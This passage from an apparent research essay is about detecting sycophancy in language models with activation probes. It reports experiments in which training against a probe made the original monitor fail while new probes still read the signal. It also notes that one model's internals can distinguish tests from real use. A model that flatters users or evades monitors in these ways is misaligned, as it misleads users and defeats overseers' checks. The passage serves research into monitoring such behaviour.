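| Mistral 7B | 28% before, 2% after | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% before, 28% after | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

Both changes are within the 0.05 margin that Pandey set in advance. The Mistral result is better evidence because its probe had more accuracy to lose. (The Gemma probe read an earlier layer than the one that scored 0.83.) The training adjusted only a small set of added weights in the attention layers, so heavier training might disturb the signal more. Pandey doesn't say whether he fitted a new probe to each trained model. If he did, the information survived, but a detector built before the training might still have failed.

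Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, measured old and new probes separately. They studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model that becomes more sycophantic during DPO even though another AI model judged fewer than 1 per cent of the training replies sycophantic. Removing suspicious examples hardly helped. They instead added a penalty to the training objective:

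penalty = λ[(*g*·*v*)(*z*·*v*)]²

*z* is the model's activations, and *v* is a direction that separates sycophantic replies from others. *g* lists how quickly the model's preference between the two replies changes with each activation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If moving the activations along *v* doesn't change the preference, *g*·*v* and the penalty are both zero. The penalty kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO while preserving most of DPO's benefits, and it also worked in models with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters.

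The penalty is also zero when *z*·*v* is zero, so a model could avoid the penalty by no longer encoding sycophancy along that direction, which would leave a detector with no signal to read. When the researchers applied the same penalty to an image classifier, it stopped encoding the penalised feature, but in OLMo the sycophancy signal remained readable. The table compares the OLMo result with two other experiments, in which the researchers trained models against probes for cheating and for harmful replies.

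| What the probe detects | How training used the probe | Measure | Original probe before | Original probe after | New linear probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Penalty above | AUROC | 0.981 | 0.931 | 1.00 |
| Cheating | Score used only as a reward | Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Cheating | Training also adjusted the activations to lower the score | Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
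| Harmful replies | Training adjusted the activations to lower the score | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

The original probe failed badly when training could lower its score by changing the activations directly. The information was still in the activations, since a new probe could find it. None of these probes detects truth, so the results apply to truth signals only by analogy. They suggest that a developer should keep the monitoring probe out of the training objective and refit it after each round.

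A new linear probe can fail too. In another experiment on images, erasing a feature's linear signal cut a new linear probe's AUROC to 0.59, while a non-linear probe still scored above 0.98. So if a linear truth probe fails on a sycophantic model, the developer can't yet conclude that the model no longer represents the truth.

### From small open models to frontier models

Pandey's models have between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, and most of the other internal evidence on sycophancy comes from the lower end of that range. Detectors may work better on larger models. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open models with up to a trillion weights, and all four of their detectors tended to catch instructed lies better in more capable models. The probes in *Telling FIBS* worked well on Qwen3.5 397B and on Kimi K3, another of the largest open models. But these experiments used instructed lies, sabotage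 and answer keys, so they don't show how well probes would work when a frontier model gives in to a user's opinion. Cooney's group also cites earlier work in which one common kind of probe did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model.

The details of the mechanism are less likely to carry over. When Pandey replaced the shared heads' outputs with their averages in Llama 3.1 70B, sycophancy rose by 3.5 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. He thinks larger models carry the signal in more places. If he is right, the important heads in a small model would be a poor guide to where to put a detector in a large one.

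Frontier models also give in less often, and perhaps for different reasons. Jiang and colleagues found that models reversed their stance at rates from 5 to 56 per cent, with lower rates in more capable models. When sycophancy is rarer, a larger share of a detector's alarms are false. On hard logic puzzles, current models gave in mostly when they had no reliable answer, so a truth probe would have nothing to compare with what they said. Detectors of influence may therefore be more useful than truth probes for these models.

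Only developers can look inside closed models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes it as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. That behavioural result doesn't show whether the model retains the truth when it is still sycophantic. The card also reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. This could make staged tests of sycophancy misleading, although Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covers experiments that inhibit such representations. With the same kind of access, the company could test a truth signal while a frontier model agrees with a false claim.

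### Testing a model whose pattern is unknown

A developer who doesn't know which pattern a model follows could begin with its behaviour and then look inside:

1. Ask each question several times without the user's opinion. If the model has no reliable answer, a truth probe has nothing to find. Swap the favoured answer to measure how far the model follows the user.
2. If the model does answer reliably, attribute the false claim to someone who knows as much as the user. If the model yields just as often, it probably trusts claims too readily, and the developer should train it to weigh its sources better.
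3. In the remaining cases, compare the truth probe's scores for sycophantic answers with its scores when the model correctly agrees with a user. If the scores differ clearly, use the probe to look for conflicts with the answer.
4. If they don't differ, train a new linear probe on conversations with pressure, then a non-linear one, and try other layers, including early ones. If all of these fail, treat the truth as lost and use an influence probe.
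5. Once the detector is running, rerun the questions behind its alarms without the user's opinion. Do the same for a random sample of the answers it passed.
6. Repeat the checks whenever the model has had further training.

The random sample shows whether the developer has chosen the wrong detector. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 10,000 answers are sycophantic. If the detector catches 80 per cent of them, a random sample of 500 answers that it passed should include about 11 sycophantic ones. If the model no longer keeps track of the truth, and the detector flags sycophantic answers no more often than others, the sample should include about 50. In either case, checking the sample and all the flagged answers takes fewer than 2,000 reruns, instead of the 10,000 needed to check every answer.
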